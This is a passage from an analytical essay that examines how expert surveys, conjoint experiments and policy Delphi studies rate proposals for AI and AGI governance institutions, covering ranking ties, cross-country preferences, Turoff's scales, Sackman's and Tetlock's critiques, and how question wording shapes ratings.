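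Near-universal approval also makes a ranking less informative. Seven practices tied for the highest approval rating, with 50 of 51 respondents in favour. Their means differ only because different numbers of people agreed strongly rather than somewhat. For example, 47 people strongly agreed with risk assessment before deployment, compared with 38 for reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it.

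The order is even less secure further down. By mean rating, the board risk committee came 26th and the internal audit team 36th, but the means would have been practically the same if five people had changed their answer on internal audit from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". The ten-place gap could therefore depend on how strongly five people agreed with a proposal they already supported.

The survey is more informative about the few practices that met resistance. About 16% of respondents disagreed that laboratories should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones, and 15% disagreed that laboratories should let researchers from rival laboratories scrutinise powerful models before deployment. These minorities are small, but well above the average disagreement of under 5%.

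These results would give little help to a laboratory that could adopt only ten of the practices, because respondents could agree with all of them without giving anything up. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices.

### An experiment that made people choose

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features researchers vary at random. The researchers can then estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's support.

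Lundgren and Tallberg ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. A survey company recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education. The respondents considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and began each topic with a short text on its benefits and risks. They then compared two proposals for regulation, which could differ in three ways:

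- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- **Authority:** government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- **Level:** the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

For each pair of proposals, respondents chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each respondent saw three pairs on each topic, and the experiment covered 256,302 proposals in all.

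A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Government authority and international rules each added only about 3 points. These estimates imply that a proposal with all three favoured features would win about 59% of the time, and one with none about 41%. The least popular safety proposal, with national rules developed by technology firms, would still win more often than the most popular innovation proposal, at about 53% compared with 47%.

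The 12-point gap understates how strongly people prefer safety when it competes directly with innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Dividing the more exact figure of 12.5 points by the remaining 57% gives a gap of about 22 points, which means respondents chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39% in direct comparisons. By the same calculation, government authority and international rules each won only about 52.5% of their direct comparisons.

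Random assignment allows the researchers to attribute these gaps to the features. Safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to involve governments or international rules, so those features could not explain why safety proposals did better. Random assignment also kept a bias towards whichever proposal came first from distorting the comparison. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap almost as large as the effect of safety. If the researchers had always put the safety proposal first, they could not have separated the two effects.

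The ratings revealed less than the choices. Proposals aimed at safety were rated only 0.22 points higher on the seven-point scale, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. When people did not have to choose, they tended to approve of most forms of regulation, much as Schuett's experts approved of most safety practices.

### Differences between countries

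Before the experiment, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, also from 1 to 7. The average was almost the same in China (5.59) and the United Kingdom (5.54), but respondents' choices in the experiment showed that the two publics wanted quite different kinds of regulation. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. A negative number means that respondents preferred the alternative.

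| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Five of these effects are too small to distinguish from chance by the usual standard: the preference for safety in China and India, the preferences about who makes the rules in India and South Africa, and the American preference for international rules. The evidence for a preference for safety is clear in five countries and only suggestive in China and India.

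The last column is discouraging for anyone proposing an international institution. American respondents showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. These two countries lead in AI, and their participation would matter most. Their results can't be seen in the average across seven countries. A treaty could have majority support in most of the world and still lack the members it needed.

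The effect of international rules also varied by topic, adding 5 points to a proposal's chances when the subject was warfare but only about 2 when it was the workplace or policing. An agency for military AI might therefore get more public support than one with a general mandate.

Social position also affected the results. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with people who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Still, most expert panel members probably resemble the first group, which is a reason not to treat their approval as a substitute for the public's.

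None of these figures measures effectiveness. The proposals stated their aims, so respondents who chose safety were choosing a goal for regulation. They had no information about whether government authorities or technology firms would prevent more accidents. The proposals also left out budgets, penalties and voting rules, so a preference for "international" rules is not necessarily support for a UN agency or for supervised computing centres.

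The experiment did not test the argument from legitimacy either. Lundgren and Tallberg cite earlier research for the claim that popular rules win more compliance, but did not measure compliance themselves. Their description of American policy also shows that governments can ignore public preferences, at least for a time. They consider the US approach closest to a combination of innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules. Their estimates imply that American respondents would choose that combination about 40% of the time, less often than any other, and would choose safety, government authority and international rules about 60% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg expect policies this far from public opinion to meet resistance, but a survey from a single month cannot show whether they will.

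## The view that elicitation should map disagreement

Counting a proposal's supporters does not show what divides them from its opponents. The Millennium Project's panel split sharply over the supervised computing centres, but the ranking shows only that the centres came fourth or fifth. Researchers who favour the policy Delphi would treat the split as the most useful result and ask what caused it.

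### Turoff's argument

Murray Turoff first reported on the policy Delphi in 1970 and explained his reasoning more fully in the 1975 handbook. He accepted that analysts can estimate particular effects of a policy, but thought their estimates would rarely settle the matter for everyone concerned. If they did, the matter would no longer be a policy question. An engineer might estimate how quickly inspectors would notice a missing shipment of AI chips, but has no special authority on whether detection at that speed would justify letting foreign inspectors into a country's data centres. In a policy debate, Turoff wrote, the expert becomes an advocate for effectiveness or efficiency and has to compete with advocates for other interests.

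Turoff therefore thought that one identifiable person, rather than the panel, should be responsible for the decision. He assumed that decision makers want an informed group to present all the options and the supporting evidence. He recommended a policy Delphi of ten to fifty people as preparation for a committee, which could then start its work knowing where people disagreed. A sponsor could ask for a design that made agreement unlikely.

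The full process has six phases. The organisers state the issue, list the options and record each panel member's initial position. They then collect the reasons for any disagreement, ask the panel to evaluate those reasons, and have it reconsider the options. This takes five rounds on paper, but most organisers use only three or four because they draft the obvious options themselves.

Turoff noticed that people with strong views often need the later rounds. When they first see that others disagree, they assume that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They realise only in the third round that the other side also thinks it has valid points, and they begin to argue more carefully. Some panels start out agreeing and end up disagreeing because members discover that the issue is more complicated than they thought.

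In 1970 the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a policy Delphi on civil defence. Participants circled "should" or "should not" in a statement to take a side, then wrote the strongest arguments they could for the different positions. They started with about seventy items and produced roughly eight times as much material as they had received. Turoff was less satisfied with a Delphi in San Mateo County, California, where around 80 residents voted on options for the county government. It showed where they agreed but did not explore why they disagreed about the rest.

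### Using the four scales

Turoff considered four scales the minimum for evaluating a policy issue. Each has four points.

| Scale | What members rate | Highest point | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Extremely beneficial, justified on its own merits | Extremely harmful, not justifiable |
| Feasibility | Options | No political or technical obstacles | Unworkable |
| Importance | Arguments | Bears directly on the major issues | Irrelevant, should be dropped |
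| Confidence | Arguments | Low risk of being wrong | Great risk of being wrong |

Rating the arguments separately helps show what a panel disagrees about. Suppose everyone agrees that it matters whether countries outside the treaty could build their own computing centres, but only half are confident that those countries could. That is mainly a factual dispute, and a study of chip supply could narrow it. Now suppose everyone is confident that the treaty would give great power to whoever ran the centres, but only half think this is important. More information about chips would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much that concentration of power matters.

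Turoff pointed out that people may rate an argument as important even though they think it is false, because others believe it. A diplomat might consider fears of secret computing centres exaggerated but still expect those fears to lead parliament to reject the treaty. Unless participants explain their ratings in writing, the organisers could mistake the diplomat's political forecast for agreement with the argument.

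Turoff also described a measure of polarisation, proposed by J. B. Schneider, that tests whether disagreement is related to people's backgrounds. The organisers work out each subgroup's average rating and add up the differences between every pair of subgroups. If diplomats average 4, engineers 3 and company staff 1, the total is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If an option's total is higher than those of other options, this suggests that the groups see it differently, so a single average for the whole panel would be misleading.

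### The Demos Helsinki study

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), of the think tank Demos Helsinki, applied the method to European AI governance in *Governing rapid technological change*. They emailed 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. In April and May 2024, 22 people answered the first questionnaire, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part, or one in seven of those invited. Only three participants worked in industry.

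The first questionnaire included eight statements about the future, which participants rated from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability. One stated that by the end of the decade, treaties or international governance bodies would have established robust instruments of global AI governance. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Rating | 1 (very low) | 2 | 3 (neutral) | 4 | 5 (very high) | Total | Mean |
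|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 21 | 4.38 |
| Probability | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 22 | 2.91 |

The statement was desirable or very desirable to 86% of those who answered, but only 28% considered it likely or very likely. (Without rounding errors, the second share is 6 out of 22, or 27%.)

Eight people thought the instruments unlikely or very unlikely, six thought them likely, and eight chose the neutral midpoint, so this does not mean that most of the panel expected global governance to fail. On Turoff's scales, the eight neutral respondents would have had to take a side or answer "no judgment". If all of them had leaned towards "likely", the share giving that answer would have been 64% instead of 27%. A neutral answer is also as ambiguous as the Millennium Project's "50/50".

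Ojanen and colleagues summarised the probability ratings as a low level of consensus on "neutral to unlikely", because 68% of the answers fell into those two categories. But "neutral to likely" covered 59%, just below the 60% they required for any consensus, so the summary makes the panel sound more pessimistic than it was.

### What a combined score would hide

An organiser who wanted a single ranking might average the two ratings. The results for four of the eight statements show the problem.

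| Statement | Desirability | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust instruments of global AI governance exist by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 3.6 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 3.6 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 | 3.0 |
| AI develops too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 | 2.9 |

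The first two statements tie when their ratings are averaged, although the gap between desirability and probability is more than twice as large for global governance as for the AI Office, the body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Multiplying the ratings instead gives 12.7 and 12.6, which barely separates the statements.

The averages for the last two statements are also almost the same. But the panel mildly favoured restrictions that few members expected, while more than 80% both expected governments to fall behind and thought this undesirable. A policymaker would want to treat these two statements very differently, and could not tell this from the combined score.

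Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts rated the most desirable measures least probable, but their figures support a weaker claim. The two most desirable statements concerned global governance and new forms of citizen participation, with mean probabilities of 2.91 and 2.82. Restrictions on larger models had a lower probability, 2.68, and the other three statements the panel favoured were only slightly more probable, at 3.09 to 3.23. With 22 respondents, the standard error of each mean is about 0.2, so these differences are small. The gap was widest for global governance and citizen participation mainly because respondents wanted them more.

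The study also asked about probability where Turoff would have asked about feasibility. A treaty can be feasible but improbable, because governments could sign it and choose not to. Someone who thinks nobody could verify a treaty and someone who thinks Washington and Beijing would refuse to sign it might both answer "unlikely", even though the first problem calls for better inspection technology and the second for diplomacy.

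### Citizen participation and other divisions

Several participants stressed the importance of citizen participation in their comments, but the panel ranked it last of five aspects of AI governance. One participant's comment suggests why. They considered citizen participation important, but thought it more important to define the governance mechanisms that citizens' views would feed into. Someone who thinks those mechanisms should come first can still value participation highly.

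Citizen participation's last place also meant very little. Each aspect's score was the sum of its ranks from 21 respondents, so a lower score was better and the average was 63. Citizen participation scored 66. Ensuring transparent, fair and trustworthy AI systems came first with 59, and the other three aspects scored 63 or 64. If one respondent who had ranked transparency first and participation last had swapped them, participation would have come first with 62.

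Transparency was also the most divisive aspect. The middle half of its rankings ran from first place to fifth, so about a quarter of the panel put it at the top and about a quarter at the bottom. When participants chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten in the same questionnaire, the lack of instruments for citizen participation came second. Participants complained that the ranking questions were difficult and that they considered many options equally important, so the organisers dropped rankings from the second round.

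In the second round, the panel rated the importance of five forums for global cooperation, and wide cooperation through the UN came last. A new scientific body for AI averaged 3.42 out of 5, almost the same as a network of AI safety institutes at 3.37. But the panel disagreed more about the scientific body, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.57, compared with 1.30 for the network. An even split between the lowest and highest ratings would give a standard deviation of about 2.

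The question may have contributed to this division because its examples of a scientific body were an "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI", which would assess research, and a "CERN for AI", which would carry it out. In the comments on industrial policy, one participant wanted a CERN for AI with 100 billion euros over ten years. Someone else might support a modest panel that wrote reports but oppose a project on that scale. Turoff had warned organisers to split compound statements into separate items, and doing so here would have shown which body people disagreed about.

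The comments also revealed a disagreement that was not visible in the ratings. Most participants gave similar estimates of how large AI's risks were, but some were thinking of nearer-term harms to society and others of long-term threats to human existence. The two groups might want quite different institutions. In the second questionnaire, the panel was divided on whether international cooperation should focus primarily on the safety of the most advanced systems.

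### What the departures from a standard Delphi cost

The study departed from a standard Delphi in two main ways. Seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, because the organisers wanted a wider range of views. They also gave participants only general findings from the first round instead of the full results, because they had too many comments to feed back in detail and wanted the second round to cover more specific policies.

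This helped them hear from more people and ask about more options. But in Turoff's method, feedback is also meant to sharpen disagreement. People read the opposing arguments, rate them and write better replies. The Demos Helsinki panel did not do this, so its members never had to answer the best case against their positions. Nor did they rate the global governance statement again, so it is unknown whether the eight neutral participants would have taken a side after reading the others' reasons.

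Vicente Oliva (2026) writes in *The art in policy Delphi practice* that a policy Delphi needs at least two rounds so that members can review the group's earlier answers in the second. The Demos Helsinki study had two rounds, but they worked more like two related surveys, so differences between them can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

Ten of the 22 original participants did not return. Turoff warned that when organisers leave a strong minority view unexplored, the dissenters often drop out, and the remaining members appear to agree more than the original panel did. There is no evidence that this happened here, but Ojanen and colleagues did not report whether the ten who left had disagreed with those who stayed. They found no systematic differences between the ratings of the seven new and twelve returning participants, although groups this small could reveal only large differences.

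These problems occur in other studies too. In *Advancing the State of Policy Delphi Practice*, de Loë, Melnychuk and colleagues (2016) reviewed 63 policy Delphis and found little consistency in their design and confusion between the aims of conventional and policy Delphis. Vicente Oliva reviewed 164 studies and found that ideas about which answers are credible often push the results towards agreement, even though dissent is valuable in this method. Researchers also disagree about what counts as agreement. Their thresholds range from 51% to 80%, and they often set them after seeing the first-round results. The 68% for "neutral to unlikely" would meet the lowest threshold but not the highest.

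### Whether a map helps a government choose

A minister deciding between a UN agency and supervised computing centres could study every argument on both sides and still not know which to build. Turoff would not have seen this as a failure, since he left the decision to the minister. Defenders of his approach can add that no survey can settle the choice, because nobody has seen either institution operate. A ranking gives the minister an answer, but it may depend on a few participants or on the scores the organisers assigned to the labels.

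This is a good reason not to treat a ranking as a decision, but it doesn't show that a map of disagreement is worth the effort. The map has to help the minister do something, such as commission a study, change a clause in the treaty or recognise that the remaining dispute is about values. The minister needs to see the arguments to do that. The Demos Helsinki article includes only selected quotations because the comments were too long to reproduce. It reports that experts thought the current geopolitical competition was bad for global governance, but it doesn't list the obstacles to a treaty or say how many participants found each one convincing. A government that wanted robust global instruments by 2030 would learn that experts liked the idea, but not which obstacle to tackle first.

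A fuller map of disagreement would also depend heavily on the people who compiled it. Turoff acknowledged that organisers can distort a policy Delphi by neglecting items or through the way they edit comments and arrange results. Organisers can publish the original comments so that others can check the summary against them, but a busy minister will probably read only the summary.

Mapping arguments does not remove the need to judge which ones are right. Turoff's confidence scale records how sure a panel is that an argument is true. Every member could be certain that inspectors would be able to trace the chips, even if smugglers could in fact hide them.

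## The view that unscored expert opinion says little about performance

Olaf Helmer ran a Delphi on the 1952 American presidential election. After four rounds, his seven panel members had converged on the forecast that Adlai Stevenson would win (Sackman, *Delphi Assessment*, 1974), but Dwight Eisenhower won in a landslide. A similar mistake about an untried institution would go unnoticed, so sceptics conclude that expert agreement shows little about performance until someone has compared judgements of that kind with outcomes.

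### Sackman's assessment

Harold Sackman made this argument most fully at RAND, where Delphi began. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. When Delphi users objected that their questionnaires were not tests, Sackman replied that the standards cover requirements for any research on people, such as who takes part and whether the answers can be reproduced.

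Sackman began with validity, which is how well a test's results match something outside the test. An aptitude test for pilots is valid if high scorers turn out to fly better. He found that Delphi organisers rarely compared forecasts with events. Some asked experts years later whether the forecasts had come true, but he thought this only checked one opinion against another.

Many forecasts could not be checked because the questions were too vague. Sackman's example was a question about when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. A respondent thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of the telephone the nineteenth, and one thinking of home computers the 1980s. He compared such questions to inkblots. A question about an institution's "effectiveness" has the same problem because it does not name a datable event.

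Panel members' reviews of their own forecasts can still be informative. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project. Sackman would have distrusted the procedure, but people have little reason to understate the accuracy of their own forecasts.

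Reliability is whether a procedure gives similar results when repeated. In one comparison, two panels separately forecast dates for the same 55 developments. The differences between their median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years, and a supporter of Delphi called the results highly consistent. Sackman calculated that a forecast could be off by seven years either way, a wide margin for events expected within about 20 years. His margin was somewhat too large, because a difference between two panels includes the errors of both. If the panels were equally noisy, each had a standard deviation of 3.54 ÷ √2, or about 2.5 years, and the margin was about five years. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the dates were right, since both panels could have made the same mistake.

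Sackman also objected that organisers often recruited acquaintances and that panel members who disliked a study tended to leave before the end. His worst example, taken from a series in *The New Yorker*, was a Delphi that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used to help the US government set a limit on workers' exposure to asbestos. Irving Selikoff was the only member of the health panel whom the asbestos industry had never paid for consulting or research. He asked why anyone should guess at the effects when studies of workers' deaths had already shown them. This objection does not apply to a panel on an AGI treaty, because there are no studies of such a treaty's effects to consult instead.

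Sackman doubted that expertise made much difference. In a Canadian study of home communications, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts. In an earlier study of 152 social and technological events, the better-informed half of the participants were right 56% of the time and the others 50%. The Canadian result shows that the two groups agreed, but not that the experts were wrong. The earlier study measured accuracy, but its 26 participants were too few to establish whether the six-point gap was real. However, *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes an experiment in which experts produced considerably better health plans than consumers did, although the consumers' plans were more innovative.

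The speed of the answers worried Sackman too. As a member of a Delphi panel, he timed his replies to a 207-item questionnaire and averaged 19 seconds on each item. He told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. Schuett's experts were slightly faster, at about 15 seconds per statement.

He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi, except perhaps as an informal way to explore ideas, until experiments had shown that it worked. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

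### Tetlock's political experts

Sackman had few long records of expert forecasts to draw on. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later assembled a much larger one, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 they had given him more than 82,000 probability estimates. For a typical question, the experts gave a probability to each of three possible futures, in which something such as economic growth or political freedom stayed about the same, increased or decreased. Tetlock then waited to see which one happened.

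The average expert did about as well as someone who gave every possible outcome a probability of one third. About 15% of the events that experts considered impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not. Experts were no more accurate within their own specialities than outside them.

Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of real knowledge. Tetlock's scoring added up the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the future that happened and 0 for the others. Giving each of three futures a probability of one third always produces a penalty of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67. An expert who gives one future 80% and the others 10% each has a penalty of 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, and so must be right more than about 57% of the time to beat equal thirds. An expert who is right half the time knows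 something, since random guessing would be right only a third of the time, but still scores worse than someone who assigns equal thirds.

Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions beat chance by a modest margin, while those who explained everything through one big idea did not. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did considerably worse than the experts, so knowledge helped somewhat. But even the better experts had at most a slim advantage over simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue.

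These results matter for AI governance because an international agency's success would depend on the kind of political behaviour that Tetlock's experts found hard to predict. But his experts answered alone, and combining their answers would have cancelled some of their errors. The simple rules also help little with an institution that has no past trend to extend. Tetlock's findings are a reason to distrust confident ratings of such an institution, but they do not provide a better way to rate it.

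### The replies to Sackman

Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested mostly on misconception, though he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified. In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses to the report.

Joseph Coates argued there that Sackman had missed the point, because he valued Delphi as a way to reach considered judgements on public questions rather than to collect data. This is a good defence of a policy Delphi. It is less helpful to someone who wants to read the Millennium Project's 51% as an estimate of how well a multi-stakeholder body would work, since on his view the percentage would not measure effectiveness.

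Peter Goldschmidt, who had helped to plan and manage a policy Delphi on drug abuse, agreed that many studies were poor but thought that Sackman had confused the method with its bad applications. This is a good answer to much of Sackman's criticism of sampling and wording, because organisers can recruit a broader panel, test their questions in advance and report who dropped out. It is a weaker answer to Sackman's argument about validity, because even careful organisers have no outcomes to check their ratings against.

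Sackman also had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, so he could not show that its users would do better without it. He wanted them to turn to social scientists trained in designing questionnaires. These specialists could probably measure opinions about an AGI treaty more reliably, but they would still be measuring opinions rather than the treaty's performance.

### Experiments with known answers

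Early comparisons between Delphi and other methods gave mixed results. O'Brien describes one experiment in which Delphi produced more accurate estimates than either a committee or a single questionnaire, and another in which it came last of three methods for the quality of its solutions. He concluded that Delphi's validity was "still unestablished" after 25 years.

Two decades later, when there was more evidence, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and counted how often Delphi did better than statistical groups and ordinary discussion groups. In a statistical group, members answer separately and researchers combine their answers.

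| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is fairly strong evidence that feedback improves on a simple average. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence against ordinary discussion is much weaker. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of each improvement. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group methods.

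Most of the experiments used questions with known answers because researchers cannot otherwise tell which group did better. Many asked for almanac facts, such as a city's population, which participants could estimate but would rarely know exactly. Others used short-term forecasts that researchers could check within months. These questions are convenient but unlike the ones organisers usually want a Delphi to answer.

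Many experiments also use students instead of experts and show them only a median or an average, without anyone's reasons, so they may underestimate what a good panel can do. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, warned about the differences between laboratory versions and the original method. Armstrong (1999), in *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, added that there were few validation studies and that researchers often left out relevant details of how they had run them.

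Whether the finding carries over to untried institutions depends on why feedback helps. Suppose a panel estimates a city's population and then sees the group's median. Members who once lived there have a good idea of the answer and keep their estimates, while members who are guessing move towards the median. The new median therefore tends to be closer to the truth. Nobody has lived under an AGI treaty, so the members who keep their estimates about one may be the most stubborn or the most committed to a political position.

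Feedback might still help with parts of the question. A former inspector may know how often governments have refused access to nuclear sites, and other panel members would do well to move towards her estimate. The experiments therefore support using a Delphi for such details more than for an overall rating of the treaty. They also give some reason to prefer a Delphi to a simple average, though its answer could still be far from the truth.

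### Learning or conformity

Sackman thought that Delphi panels converged mainly because members gave in to the group. He compared the members to people in an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three who could hear one another's answers. Their estimates soon converged, although the light had not moved.

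People can also converge on a false answer when a true one exists. OBrien mentions three studies in which researchers gave Delphi panels invented first-round results, and the second-round averages moved towards the invented ones. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then showed them a false group answer. Most moved towards it, and the effect grew over the rounds. Participants also generally became more confident.

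Close agreement among final answers does not show that they are right. In the 1930s Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He later gave the same people past membership figures that he had multiplied by five, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. Another 376 people had the correct figures, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 33,000 to 38,000. Relative to the size of their answers, the misinformed people agreed slightly more closely than those with the correct figures.

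The same point holds when nobody supplies false information. Suppose the five experts in the invented panel on the computing centres had each moved halfway towards their first median of 5 without learning anything and, for the sake of the calculation, that there is a correct rating.

| Round | Ratings | Interquartile range | Average error if 5 is correct | Average error if 9 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
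| First | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 4–8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Second | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 6.5, 7 | 4.5–6.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The interquartile range halves whether the correct rating is 5 or 9. If it is 5, the average error also halves, but if it is 9, the experts have become less accurate. An organiser who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether their accuracy has improved or worsened.

When the answers are known, researchers can tell whether feedback makes people more accurate or only makes them conform. In 1968 RAND gave almanac questions to 14 groups of students, and feedback improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. The students' revisions moved toward both the group's median and the true answer, so they were not merely conforming. With questions about an AGI treaty, researchers can measure movement toward the median but not toward the true answer, because nobody knows it.

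The reasons members give are some help. If a median moves after one member points out a loophole in the treaty, the panel has probably responded to the argument as well as to the numbers. But false arguments can also persuade people, and organisers can slant the feedback. John Ludlow, who ran Delphis on water pollution and regional planning in Michigan, wrote in Linstone and Turoff's handbook that the techniques could be a powerful tool for manipulating opinion and policy.

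### Answering for effect

Experts who conform may still be trying to give their honest opinion, but others may choose a rating for the effect it will have. One member of the Millennium Project's panel gave a 10 to a requirement to watch for early signs of artificial superintelligence (AI beyond human control and understanding). The participant thought the idea was valuable, but said they gave the 10 mostly to make informed discussion of it more likely.

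The same participant gave a 7 to the requirement that an AGI be able to distinguish how people act from how they should act. They doubted that this was realistic but scored it higher because they wanted people to strive for it. In a comment on another question, a participant liked the idea of building UN governance software into every AGI but lowered their score to 7 because it seemed unrealistic.

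These comments concern the 41 requirements, not the five institutional models, and they do not show how common such reasoning was. The participants were saying what rules a governance system should contain, so they could reasonably consider what they wanted. The comments are a bigger problem for anyone who treats the scores as predictions. The ranking counted only 9s and 10s, so a participant who wanted to promote an idea had a reason to score it that high.

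Scoring experts' answers discourages them from exaggerating. Suppose an expert believes that a treaty has a 60% chance of entering into force by 2035, and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the expert says 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If the expert says 90% to encourage governments, the expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. An expert who anonymously rates an institution that may never exist faces no such penalty. Testing experts on questions with known answers, as the risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed, would not fully solve this problem, because an expert could answer those questions honestly and still exaggerate about the treaty.

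## Whether ratings follow the institution or its description

Experts who rate an AGI agency know it only from the organisers' description, which is a sentence or two long. Even if they answer honestly, a different description of the same agency might have produced a different rating.

### The wording of the five models

The Millennium Project asked about each of its five models in a single sentence beginning "How effective would". The sentences differ in the kinds of information they give participants, as well as in the institutions they describe.

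In the question about the multi-stakeholder body, the organisers wrote that narrow AI systems would implement "functions, requirements (listed above)". These were the 41 requirements that participants had just rated, including the popular rules about off-switches. None of the other four questions mentioned them, although the organisers had introduced 28 of the 41 as features of a UN AGI agency or its licensing system. Anyone reading the questions literally would have compared a multi-stakeholder body with these requirements to a UN agency without them. The phrase also supplies part of the answer, since a body that managed to implement such requirements would already be fairly effective.

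The question on the UN AGI agency named the three organisations that would share its work, including the World Trade Organization, but did not describe what each would do. Participants therefore had little to judge except the organisations' reputations. At least four of the 15 published comments called existing institutions bureaucratic, slow or untrustworthy. One participant trusted the UN but doubted that trade agreements had anything to do with governing intelligent beings.

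None of the ten comments on the two-division agency made the complaint about bureaucracy, although that agency would also belong to the UN. Seven discussed the boundary between narrow AI and AGI, or between the two divisions, which the question had drawn attention to. But some participants may have felt they had already made their point about the UN.

The organisers added a comparison to their description of decentralised AGI, saying that nobody would own it, "like no one owns the Internet". This could make the model more appealing to people who think the Internet has worked well. One participant expected it to be chaotic, "but so is the internet". Another replied that the Internet does have owners and called such oversimplifications dangerous.

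Only the question on the computing centres stated a restriction, a limit on where the most powerful chips could go. Participants objected that this would take away companies' profits and that nobody had time to define "most powerful". A UN agency might impose equally strict restrictions. One of the 41 requirements was the power to intercept chip deliveries and electricity for serious repeat offenders, but the organisers left this out of the question on the agency. The wording on the centres was not entirely unfavourable, because it also mentioned that every country in the treaty would have equal access.

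Any of these phrases could have raised or lowered a rating. Nobody can measure by how much, because every participant read the same version of each question.

### Similar requirements with different scores

Some of the 41 requirements are close in meaning, which allows a rough check. The table gives the share of participants who rated each one 9 or 10.

| One version | Share | A similar version | Share |
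|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% | Output must carry a notice that an AGI generated it | 60% |
| People or an automatic system can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% | The developer proves that an AGI shuts down automatically if it breaks the rules | 65% |
| Built-in audit software pauses an AGI after unexpected behaviour | 55% | Built-in software connects an AGI to governance systems for continuous auditing | 29% |

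The gap in the last row probably reflects more than wording, since a permanent connection to governments is more intrusive than a pause after something goes wrong. The two versions in the first row are much closer in meaning, but their scores still differ by 14 percentage points. That is more than the roughly nine-point gap between the most and least popular institutional models, though participants rated the models on a different scale. The notice about output may have seemed broader because it could apply to a spreadsheet as well as a conversation.

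The surrounding questions may also have contributed. The rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI appeared in a set of rules for AGI systems, while the notice about output appeared among the conditions for a licence. One participant rated the whole set of rules higher than the two sets before it because they "are very clear and apply strictly to the AGI". Clear wording improves a question, but it does not make the rule more effective.

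### The order of the questions

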